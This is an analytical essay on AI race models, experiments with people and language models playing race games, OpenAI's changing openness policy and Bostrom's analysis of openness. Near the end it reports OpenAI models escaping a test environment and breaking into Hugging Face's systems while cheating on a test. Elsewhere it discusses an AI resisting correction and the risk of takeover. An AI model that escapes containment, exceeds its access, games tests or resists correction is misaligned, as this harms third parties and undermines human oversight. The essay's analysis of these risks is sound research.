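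Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk and makes the number of teams matter proportionally more. The paper has a second formula for when *µ* is greater than *e*, because some leaders are then far enough ahead to choose full safety. At an enmity of 0.1, this formula gives a risk of 10 percent for two teams, 22 percent for five and 38 percent for ten.

### How knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed races in which teams know less. In one case, no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *seε*/*µ*. It also loses *ε*/*n*, because the extra risk matters only if it wins. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again capped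 at 1.

In the other setting, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risks. The table shows the average chance of disaster that the formulas imply.

| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
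| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, teams that don't know their capabilities are never less safe than teams that do. Two teams with *µ* = 2 and full enmity take every precaution if they know nothing, since a small cut in safety would improve their chances of winning too little to be worth it. If they learn their capabilities, some pairs find that they are nearly level, and the leader then cuts precautions to stay ahead. Bostrom later argued that openness can make races closer, which would also increase risk in this model because a smaller lead means less safety.

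It may not be possible to keep the teams ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were ignorant in this way, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That is harder to believe of companies that release new models every few months and see one another's test results.

The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. In their model of two states, a higher score improves a state's chances by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99 percent when it is 20. When capabilities are public, states compete less if they discover a wide gap but sharply cut their precautions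 if they discover a narrow one. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect outweighs the second unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than each state knowing only its own capability. The warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to races in which a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

In the 2013 model, adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. But the risk is already small under these conditions, so the result offers little reassurance to anyone who expects a close race.

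### One prize, one round and no regulator

In the 2013 model, the winner of the race takes a single prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by letting the teams promise in advance to give part of the prize away. If they pledge half to causes they value as highly as their own profits, losing is half as bad for them, so enmity falls by half. Five such teams, fully informed and with *µ* = 1, would be about as safe as two teams that pledged nothing, with a risk of about 67 percent in both cases. The pledge reduces risk less the more the teams dislike the causes, and not at all if they consider the donations as bad as a disaster. A winner with a powerful enough AI might also break its pledge, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a winner could disrupt legal proceedings against it.

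In an extension of the model that is not in the paper, a regulator who could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.5 would also reduce the risk. At full enmity, the second team would drop to 0.5 instead of 0, and the leader could choose 0.5 plus its lead and still win. The average risk would fall from 67 to 21 percent with two teams and from 91 to 41 percent with ten. Ten regulated teams would be safer than two unregulated ones, although ten might be much harder to inspect.

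The same arithmetic applies if some safety work does not slow a team down. Developers need AI that follows instructions in order to sell it or use it in their own research, so they may do some of this work anyway. If the first half of all precautions did not slow a team down, nobody would gain by skipping them, and the risks would again be 21 and 41 percent. The race would give teams a reason to skip only the precautions that take extra time, such as a long delay before launch, though these may be the ones that matter most.

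Real developers also choose more than once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds. Each round brings some income, and the first developer to finish gets a large prize. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers imitate whichever strategy earns more.

The results depend heavily on the length of the race. Safe strategies do well in a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. In a short race, the prize matters more. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off with safe development once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 percent, yet developers keep choosing unsafe work until it exceeds 78 percent. Regulation helps between those two thresholds. Below 33 percent, speed is better for society in the model, and above 78 percent, developers choose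 safe work anyway. Han and colleagues report that these results also hold with more than two developers and when setbacks hurt others. The findings suggest that the dispute over decentralization should focus less on the number of developers and more on the size and nearness of the prize. A hard takeoff would make the race resemble the short one.

### Splitting an industry among more firms

Of the later papers, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) deals most directly with the number of firms. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

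In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they still race. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, each firm reasons that a rival's disaster would harm it anyway, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

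Whether extra resources raise or lower the risk also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. With few firms, more resources for each can make AGI safer, because some of the money goes into precautions. Limiting everyone's computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can reduce it in some circumstances, and so can a cautious public project, even though it adds a competitor. The effect of a new competitor evidently depends on its aims as well as on how many competitors there already are.

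This supports the critics of decentralization more firmly than the 2013 model does, because here a firm's budget limits its combined spending on speed and safety. But the comparison holds the industry's total resources fixed, whereas a new company often brings new investors, and a merged company may attract more money than its parts did. The model also doesn't give the number of firms at which the real industry would become too crowded, because nobody has measured the quantities that number depends on.

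### Whether rivals can hold one another back

Advocates of decentralization reply that rivals may also compete to be safer. Customers and governments may prefer the company with the better safety record, and every company has a motive to expose its rivals' faults. The models partly support this reply. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to slower, safer work gives its competitors a reason to slow down as well, and UChicago Harris notes that all of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be credible, because merely announcing good intentions gives rivals no reason to change course.

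In the model by Han and colleagues, an unsafe developer may be caught by others and then earns nothing that round. This can be enough to make safe development the better strategy in a long race, but it may not be in a short one. In one simulated race of 100 rounds, unsafe developers had a 50 percent chance of exposure in each round and a 60 percent risk of a setback, yet unsafe development still dominated because losing a few rounds' income mattered little next to the final prize. More rivals would presumably catch more faults, but for this to help, exposure has to come before the disaster and deprive the unsafe developer of a substantial share of the prize.

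Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without any government. They wrote shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster unless the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. When it is ahead, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits.

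A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's improves. In the simplest version, the danger per unit of time is a constant *λ* whenever AI is ahead of safety. The outcome for two firms that start level, exactly abreast of safety research, depends on where *λ* lies:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
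- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If *λ* is higher still, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Greater danger makes the firms more careful, because they would lose their own future profits in a disaster. In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a small leader faces a rival that keeps racing. The leader would earn 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races, although both firms would prefer to slow down together.

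Secrecy makes restraint harder here. If a firm can hide its internal progress for a time *L*, it can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased systems. This reverses the 2013 advice about information because firms that choose repeatedly can use information to punish cheating. Each team in the 2013 model chooses once, so it can use information only to judge how close the race is.

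An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), treats stopping as permanent. It finds that if poor monitoring means that firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When firms have low trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends this way. But monitoring may not help at every stage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verifying research slows a race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when a firm might break out.

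These models of restraint have two firms each, so they do not establish that ten firms could restrain themselves. Each of the ten would have more rivals to watch and more reason to doubt that all of them would hold back. But two bitter enemies might trust each other less than five companies that shared evaluators and a legal system.

### People and language models in the same race

All of this is theory, and experiments on how people behave in an AI race have only begun. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which advanced their company one step, or unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race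 lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they were tied.

The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, two players who were always safe would earn 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 61 points if the maximum was 10 percent, but only 7 if it was 90 percent. People often chose unsafe development even when the maximum was 90 percent.

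Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60, and that risk-seeking people would play less safely. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. An opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe response by about 80 percent for a player who had been safe in the previous round and was level with the opponent.

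The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind took more risks if both sides had been safe in the previous round, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The finding fits the 2013 model, where the second team takes fewer precautions than the leader, but it needs a new experiment designed to test it.

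The experiment didn't test how the number of competitors affects safety, because there were always two. It also didn't test whether competition made people reckless, since nobody played without a rival. The setback affected only the winner, whereas an AGI disaster would also harm those who had been careful. Players responded strongly to their opponent's last move. They tended to play unsafely after an unsafe move and were more likely to play safely after a safe one, which lends some support to both sides of the argument about rivalry.

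Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and extended it to as many as five companies. In the two-company game, 17 percent of GPT-5-nano's choices over the first five rounds were unsafe, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Human players averaged 56 percent and differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did.

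Pham and colleagues then ran 180 races with three, four or five companies. The share of unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies. For GPT-5-nano, it was 16.2 percent with three companies, 26.8 percent with four and 21.9 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 percent.

The experiment by Pham and colleagues is weak evidence against the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payment rules changed with the number of companies. If everyone plays safe, each company earns 1 point per round in a race of two, a third of a point in a race of three and nothing in a race of four, and loses a fifth of a point in a race of five. The instructions were also longer for larger groups. Pham and colleagues say they cannot isolate an effect of group size.

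The language models may also not have understood the game well. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The models that were given different risk attitudes in their instructions played unsafely 50 to 98 percentage points more often with the boldest attitude than with the most cautious. An AI system running a company's research might well behave as recklessly as its instructions encouraged, but these results give no reason to treat language models as stand-ins for the people who run AI companies.

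### Two states and a moratorium

In the 2013 model, teams adjust their safety by degrees. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models two states that either race to superintelligence or pause. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers. The states' decisions depend on the capability gap between them, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and the harm *C* from losing control of it, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

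In a simplified case where a state is sure to win if it races and a pause is worth 0, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is negative when *C* exceeds about 5.7. A government that considers the loss of control six times as bad as victory is good should therefore prefer to pause, out of self-interest alone. Roussel and colleagues present such high costs as an addition to the 2013 model, but in that model any enmity below 1 already made disaster worse than losing. Limiting states to two policies changes the results more than the high costs do.

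They find four kinds of outcome. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, most readily when they are nearly level. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the weaker state races, hoping to overtake it.

Other work suggests that the weaker state may hold back. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The level of hostility between the United States and China therefore matters a good deal. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) urge Washington to avoid provoking a race with China.

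Roussel and colleagues limit their model to two states because so few have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. If more states could build it, a moratorium would be much harder to keep. Each additional state would have to fear catastrophe enough to pause, or trust all the others to pause, and a single state that did neither could restart the race.

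## OpenAI's founding plan of 2015 and what became of it

In most of the race models, an extra competitor increases the danger. In December 2015 a group of Silicon Valley investors and researchers launched a new competitor, OpenAI, because they believed it would make AI safer. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. OpenAI was a non-profit that promised to share its work, so its plan was to decentralize AI both by adding a developer and by offering that developer's technology to everyone else.

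### Many AIs instead of one

OpenAI's founding announcement, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." Musk and Altman explained their reasons that month to the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview whose main exchanges the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk said "we want AI to be widespread" and thought that many AIs would probably be better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's technology to surpass human intelligence and promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, though people who adapted it would not have to share their changes.

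Levy asked whether this would help a villain, whom he called Dr. Evil. Altman answered that humanity already keeps its villains in check because most people are good, and that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI" (quoted from a biography in Greenspun (2023), *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*).

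This defence works only if the AIs do what their users want, the well-meaning users notice an attack in time to stop it, and the AIs are about equally strong. If ten out of a thousand equally strong AIs are hostile, the defenders outnumber them 99 to 1, but that doesn't help against an attack that succeeds within an hour. Greg Brockman, another founder, mentioned the need for similar strength in March 2016, when a fact checker from *Wired* asked about the plan. He thought that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could restrain any one bad actor, but added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

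### The fear of Google

Brockman's reply is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that became public because Musk sued OpenAI. The earliest messages show how much the founders worried about Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

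Musk wanted to call the laboratory Freemind. According to Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he meant the name to signal the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress.

The founders privately planned to keep more control over the technology than they told Levy. In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, should decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the right use was not obvious. Musk agreed. In October Altman suggested a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. A few weeks later he promised Levy that everything would be available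 to everyone. He could keep both commitments only if OpenAI never built anything dangerous, which was unlikely for a laboratory that hoped to surpass human intelligence.

### The bomb that anyone could build

Alexander replied to the founders six days after the announcement with a story set in 1920. In it, some wealthy and educated people fear that the first nation with an atomic bomb will rule the world. They start their own research project and learn that a bomb needs uranium, which one country might monopolize. So they invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T engine, but a small mistake in building it would blow up half the planet. They send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

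Alexander thought the founders worried too much about Dr. Evil, since anyone who could control the first superintelligence would already have solved the hardest problem. He was more concerned about a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins if they are equally able. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers will join him and give him a lead. If he publishes the design before the safety work is finished, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it without waiting.

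The 2013 race model gives the same result, because if publication made all teams equally capable, no team could slow down to work on safety without falling behind.

Alexander's argument rests on two assumptions, one of which is a hard takeoff. He pointed out that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only some tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He suspected that a few basic principles might be enough for an AI as intelligent as a cow, and that programmers could then reach human and then superhuman intelligence by simulating more neurons. But most of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from knowledge that many people accumulated and shared over thousands of years, so the example does not show that a single mind can make the same leap alone in a month.

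The other assumption is that the control problem is unsolved. Google Maps has occasionally directed drivers over cliffs, despite years of work by excellent engineers and millions of users. Google can correct such mistakes, but a more powerful AI with a similar fault in its goals might resist correction. Tests on a system as intelligent as a cow might not show how it would behave once superhuman, because it would then have many more ways to cause trouble.

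### If an assumption is false

If takeoff is slow and AI is easy to control, the main question is who controls it, and Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case.

If takeoff is slow but the control problem is unsolved, the first failures will probably happen in systems too weak to destroy the world. Publication then gives outsiders a chance to find the faults, but it also gives careless developers each new system before anyone has corrected it. Alexander's essay does not settle which effect is larger. This case is the closest to what has happened since. AI has improved over years, not weeks, and in August 2026 Alexander considered the control problem still unsolved, writing that "nobody knows how to align AI".

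If there is a hard takeoff but AI is controllable, the first owner could rule everyone. Alexander concluded that in this case people should worry about Dr. Evil and not give him their research. The founders could answer that secrecy would leave the future to whoever ran the leading laboratory. But publication would prevent this only if several groups finished at almost the same time, since even a lead of a few days might be decisive.

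The two assumptions do not have to be probable for the argument to work. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that both are true, and that publication would then raise the risk of extinction by 50 percentage points. This adds 5 points to the overall risk. Suppose also that in all other cases publication would lower the risk of a permanent dictatorship by 4 points, which subtracts 3.6. Publication is then a bad bet even for someone who considers the two outcomes equally terrible. If the chance that both assumptions are true is only 2 percent, publication adds 1 point and subtracts 3.9, and it becomes a good bet for the same person. (The numbers are invented.)

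Alexander identified a third assumption in August 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He explains that he and other critics had expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, and did not yet know how much computing power it would take to train advanced AI. If they had been right, anyone with the code could have become a leading AI developer, just as anyone with an old car could build the bomb in his story. He now thinks that people who download a model can use it but cannot push it beyond the frontier. He finds this less frightening and is neutral about open weights. He had been partly right about simulated neurons, because larger networks did bring great improvements, but each enlargement required a great deal of money and hardware.

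### Whether governments would restrain a dominant company

Alexander also argued that the danger OpenAI wanted to prevent was small. If a company monopolized AI, the US government would break it up, as it had threatened to do with Microsoft. The government would probably act against anyone who became even a quarter as powerful as itself. A company could escape only if its AI became able to defeat the US military before anyone noticed. That would require a hard takeoff, in which OpenAI's plan would be useless anyway.

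This argument is most convincing for a company that grows slowly, in public and against the government's wishes. Even then, the Microsoft case is only limited reassurance. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft split in two, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later and the company stayed whole. As Alexander himself noted, Microsoft lost its dominance because Apple and Google outcompeted it.

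A government might also want a powerful AI company, to supply its army or to keep ahead of another country. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman an article about China's ambitions in AI. Brockman replied with a path for OpenAI from non-profit to for-profit company to "government project", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. A government that owned the dominant AI could hardly act as an outside check on it, and an American regulator could not break up a Chinese laboratory.

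Alexander's later view of politics makes the claim harder to defend. In 2026 he argued that governments hate to prepare for disasters but love to react to them, so campaigners should demand action in advance only where a reaction would come too late. He had an AI takeover in mind, but the same reasoning would apply if people in a company seized power, because they would then control the government that was supposed to react.

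His second argument does not depend on governments. He would prefer constitutional government, but he did not think rule by Google was nearly as bad as human extinction. Someone who agrees can reject OpenAI's plan without trusting regulators, provided that the plan increases the risk of extinction.

### "Less open" after three weeks

On 2 January 2016, Musk received an email criticizing OpenAI. The sender, whose name is blacked out in the published copy, had seen Musk and his colleagues praising open-source AI in interviews. The sender warned that this approach would not magically solve the safety problem, was "actually very dangerous", and might increase the risk to the world. He or she linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious points and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

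Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research. Sutskever replied within an hour. He agreed that if there was a hard takeoff, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed five minutes later, writing "Yup".

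OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 to answer Musk's complaint that it had betrayed its founding promise. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. The email supports this conclusion about sharing research, but it does not show that the founders' fear of concentrated power was insincere. Altman had told Musk privately in June 2015, when he was not trying to persuade recruits, that a "distributed" future seemed the safest.

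The founders made some of their reservations public. On an early page of its website, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but said it expected to have formal processes for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns. Brockman told the *Wired* fact checker much the same. Sutskever went further in his email, saying OpenAI could withhold the science in general once AGI was near. One laboratory would then own the AGI and distribute its benefits, and everybody else would depend on that laboratory's goodwill. Musk and Altman had presented OpenAI to Levy as a way to avoid such dependence.

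### The price of catching up

In 2017 the founders realized how much hardware they would need. In June, Sutskever reported that researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment. Before this, a university laboratory could compete with Google, whose extra machines only allowed it to run more experiments at once. Now the smallest competitive cluster was 10 to 100 times as large as before. In July he proposed expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 and securing "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, still an enormous amount for a charity.

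These proposals were hard to reconcile with the 2015 plan. Many AIs can check one another only if they are about equally strong, so an overwhelming advantage for OpenAI would remove the protection that Altman had described to Levy. And if only a few organizations could afford the hardware, published research would help them most. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI might be "making things worse" if it did its research in the open but could not seriously compete with Google, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale.

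The founders agreed to create a for-profit company but disagreed over who would control it. Under one proposal, Musk would have owned 51.2 percent. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and objected that his terms would let him become a dictator if he chose. OpenAI rejected the terms, and Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. His colleagues evidently took the danger of concentrated power seriously enough to lose their main donor over it, although they had already accepted that OpenAI would share less of its science.

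OpenAI's charter, published that April, made the change official. In it, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It also promised that if a careful project with good values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. This would have united the leading projects shortly before AGI was built, which is nearly the opposite of having many AIs keep one another in check.

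### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first withheld a prominent model in February 2019. GPT-2 could write fairly coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It therefore released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had built and published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay gave researchers some time to study the risks, but it could not have stopped determined people from obtaining a dangerous model for long.

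In March 2019, between the first and second releases, OpenAI set up a company whose investors could earn a limited profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year (Fortune, 2023). When OpenAI finished the much larger GPT-3 in 2020, it sold access over the internet and kept the weights private. It gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, few outsiders could run so large a model, and a company that controls access can cut off people who misuse the model. Being able to cut off misuse is a safety advantage, but selling access to fund research comes close to the private benefit that OpenAI's early website had ruled out.

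When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told *The Verge* that month that competition was the more important reason for the moment, but that he expected safety to become more important as models grew more powerful. He also said of the earlier policy of open research, "we were wrong". Musk had complained in February that OpenAI had become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft".

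### A partial return to open models

In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a strong reasoning model, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new policy was not their highest priority. In March he announced an open-weight model. Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that OpenAI postponed the model indefinitely in July because of security concerns and released two models in August.

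OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the two gpt-oss models as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial models, on tests of reasoning, and could run on a single high-end chip. The smaller needed only as much memory as a good laptop has. Altman told Fortune (2025) that he wanted "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible", which sounded much like the company's 2015 plan. But OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, including GPT-5, which it released two days after gpt-oss.

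Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to imitate an attacker by training versions that never refused a request and specialized in biology or computer attacks. Neither reached the level that OpenAI classifies as high capability under its safety rules, and three independent groups of experts reviewed the method. This test was more serious than anything OpenAI had planned in 2015 because it measured what a malicious user could make of the model. However, it relied on the training methods of 2025. Attackers may find better methods, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights if they do.

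In July 2026 OpenAI publicly supported open models again by signing Microsoft's open letter in favour of them, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, with OpenAI joining late. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which did not sign, had argued that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update them. The same month, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a test. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) calls this a live test of Amodei's argument. The incident supports both sides, because OpenAI's control of the weights did not prevent the break-in, but no one could have stopped such a model everywhere if thousands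 of people had already downloaded it.

OpenAI's strongest models remain closed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's new model, Astra, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules, which requires stronger safeguards. Customers pay to use it through OpenAI's systems.

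### Why the openness did not last

OpenAI's founders wanted many powerful AIs to hold one another in check. The company stopped publishing its best models when they could do little more than write plausible text, so it never tested that idea. Its history therefore does not show that openness fails as a safety policy.

Musk argues that OpenAI gave up openness for money. A court could have examined this claim, but in May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Money explains much of the timing. OpenAI began to sell access soon after it took on investors, and Sutskever put competition first when he explained why it published so little about GPT-4. But Altman had planned a veto on dangerous releases before OpenAI had a name, and Sutskever had planned for it to become less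 open a year before anyone estimated the cost of the hardware. With unlimited donations, OpenAI would probably have published more about GPT-4 but still kept Astra's weights private.

The plan was unstable mainly because its aims conflicted. To prevent Google from monopolizing AGI, OpenAI had to keep up with Google, but everything it published helped Google too. Sutskever's solution was to share the technology while it was weak and stop as it became powerful. Outsiders would then lose access just as its owner became able to dominate them. They could rely only on the owner's character and the rules binding that owner, and in 2017 the founders did not trust even one another with that much power.

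The founders did add a competitor to Google, and others followed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. AGI development became less concentrated than the founders had feared in 2015, but through rivalry between companies that keep their best models closed. Alexander had also feared this kind of rivalry, and ended his essay worrying that so many careless teams were already rushing forward that no careful one could keep pace.

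## Bostrom's 2016 analysis of openness in AI development

OpenAI's founders had defended openness in interviews and emails, and Alexander had answered them on a blog. In 2016 Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, knew of no academic work on the question and wrote a paper about it, which *Global Policy* published in 2017. Decentralization here means openness, specifically releasing all source code as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He concluded that openness would probably do good for some years but could leave developers too little time to make their systems safe when superhuman AI was close.

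### Near-term benefits and long-term problems

One person's use of an algorithm does not limit anyone else's, so publishing existing code spreads its benefits at almost no cost. Bostrom expected this effect to be small because so much AI research was already public. Over several years, openness also changes how much companies invest. A law requiring all of them to publish might discourage research, because competitors could copy the results for free. He thought a single laboratory's decision to be open would probably speed up progress, since it would not weaken everyone's incentives in this way.

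Bostrom expected faster progress to be good on balance in this period. For example, self-driving vehicles might prevent most of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths then occurring each year. He acknowledged the dangers of AI weapons and surveillance but thought good effects in the same areas were about as plausible.

For the long term, Bostrom considered both the control problem and what he called the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people or institutions that AI makes powerful use it for the common good. For example, an AI that perfectly obeyed a tyrant would solve the control problem but not the political one.

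Openness could affect both problems by speeding up AI development, making the race closer, and letting more outsiders take part. Bostrom gave the least weight to speed, since a little more openness would not much change when advanced AI arrives. Faster progress would still leave less time to prepare. Safety researchers already publish most of their work, so more openness would accelerate other AI research more than theirs.

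### Six months of safety work

Openness narrows the gaps between rivals, because those who have the same algorithms can differ only in their computers and data. Bostrom imagined a developer whose AI is fully functional but who needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. If, for illustration, the nearest rival is nine months behind, the developer can finish this work and still launch first. If published research has cut the gap to two months, the rival can launch four months before the safety work is finished. The careful developer must then either launch without the safeguards or let the rival launch first and decide what happens.

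A large enough group of rivals would probably include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and would also find it harder to agree to wait.

This argument assumes that developers cannot do the safety work in advance. If researchers had published a general control method years earlier, even a developer with no lead could use it. Bostrom was most worried that the method might depend on details of the finished system.

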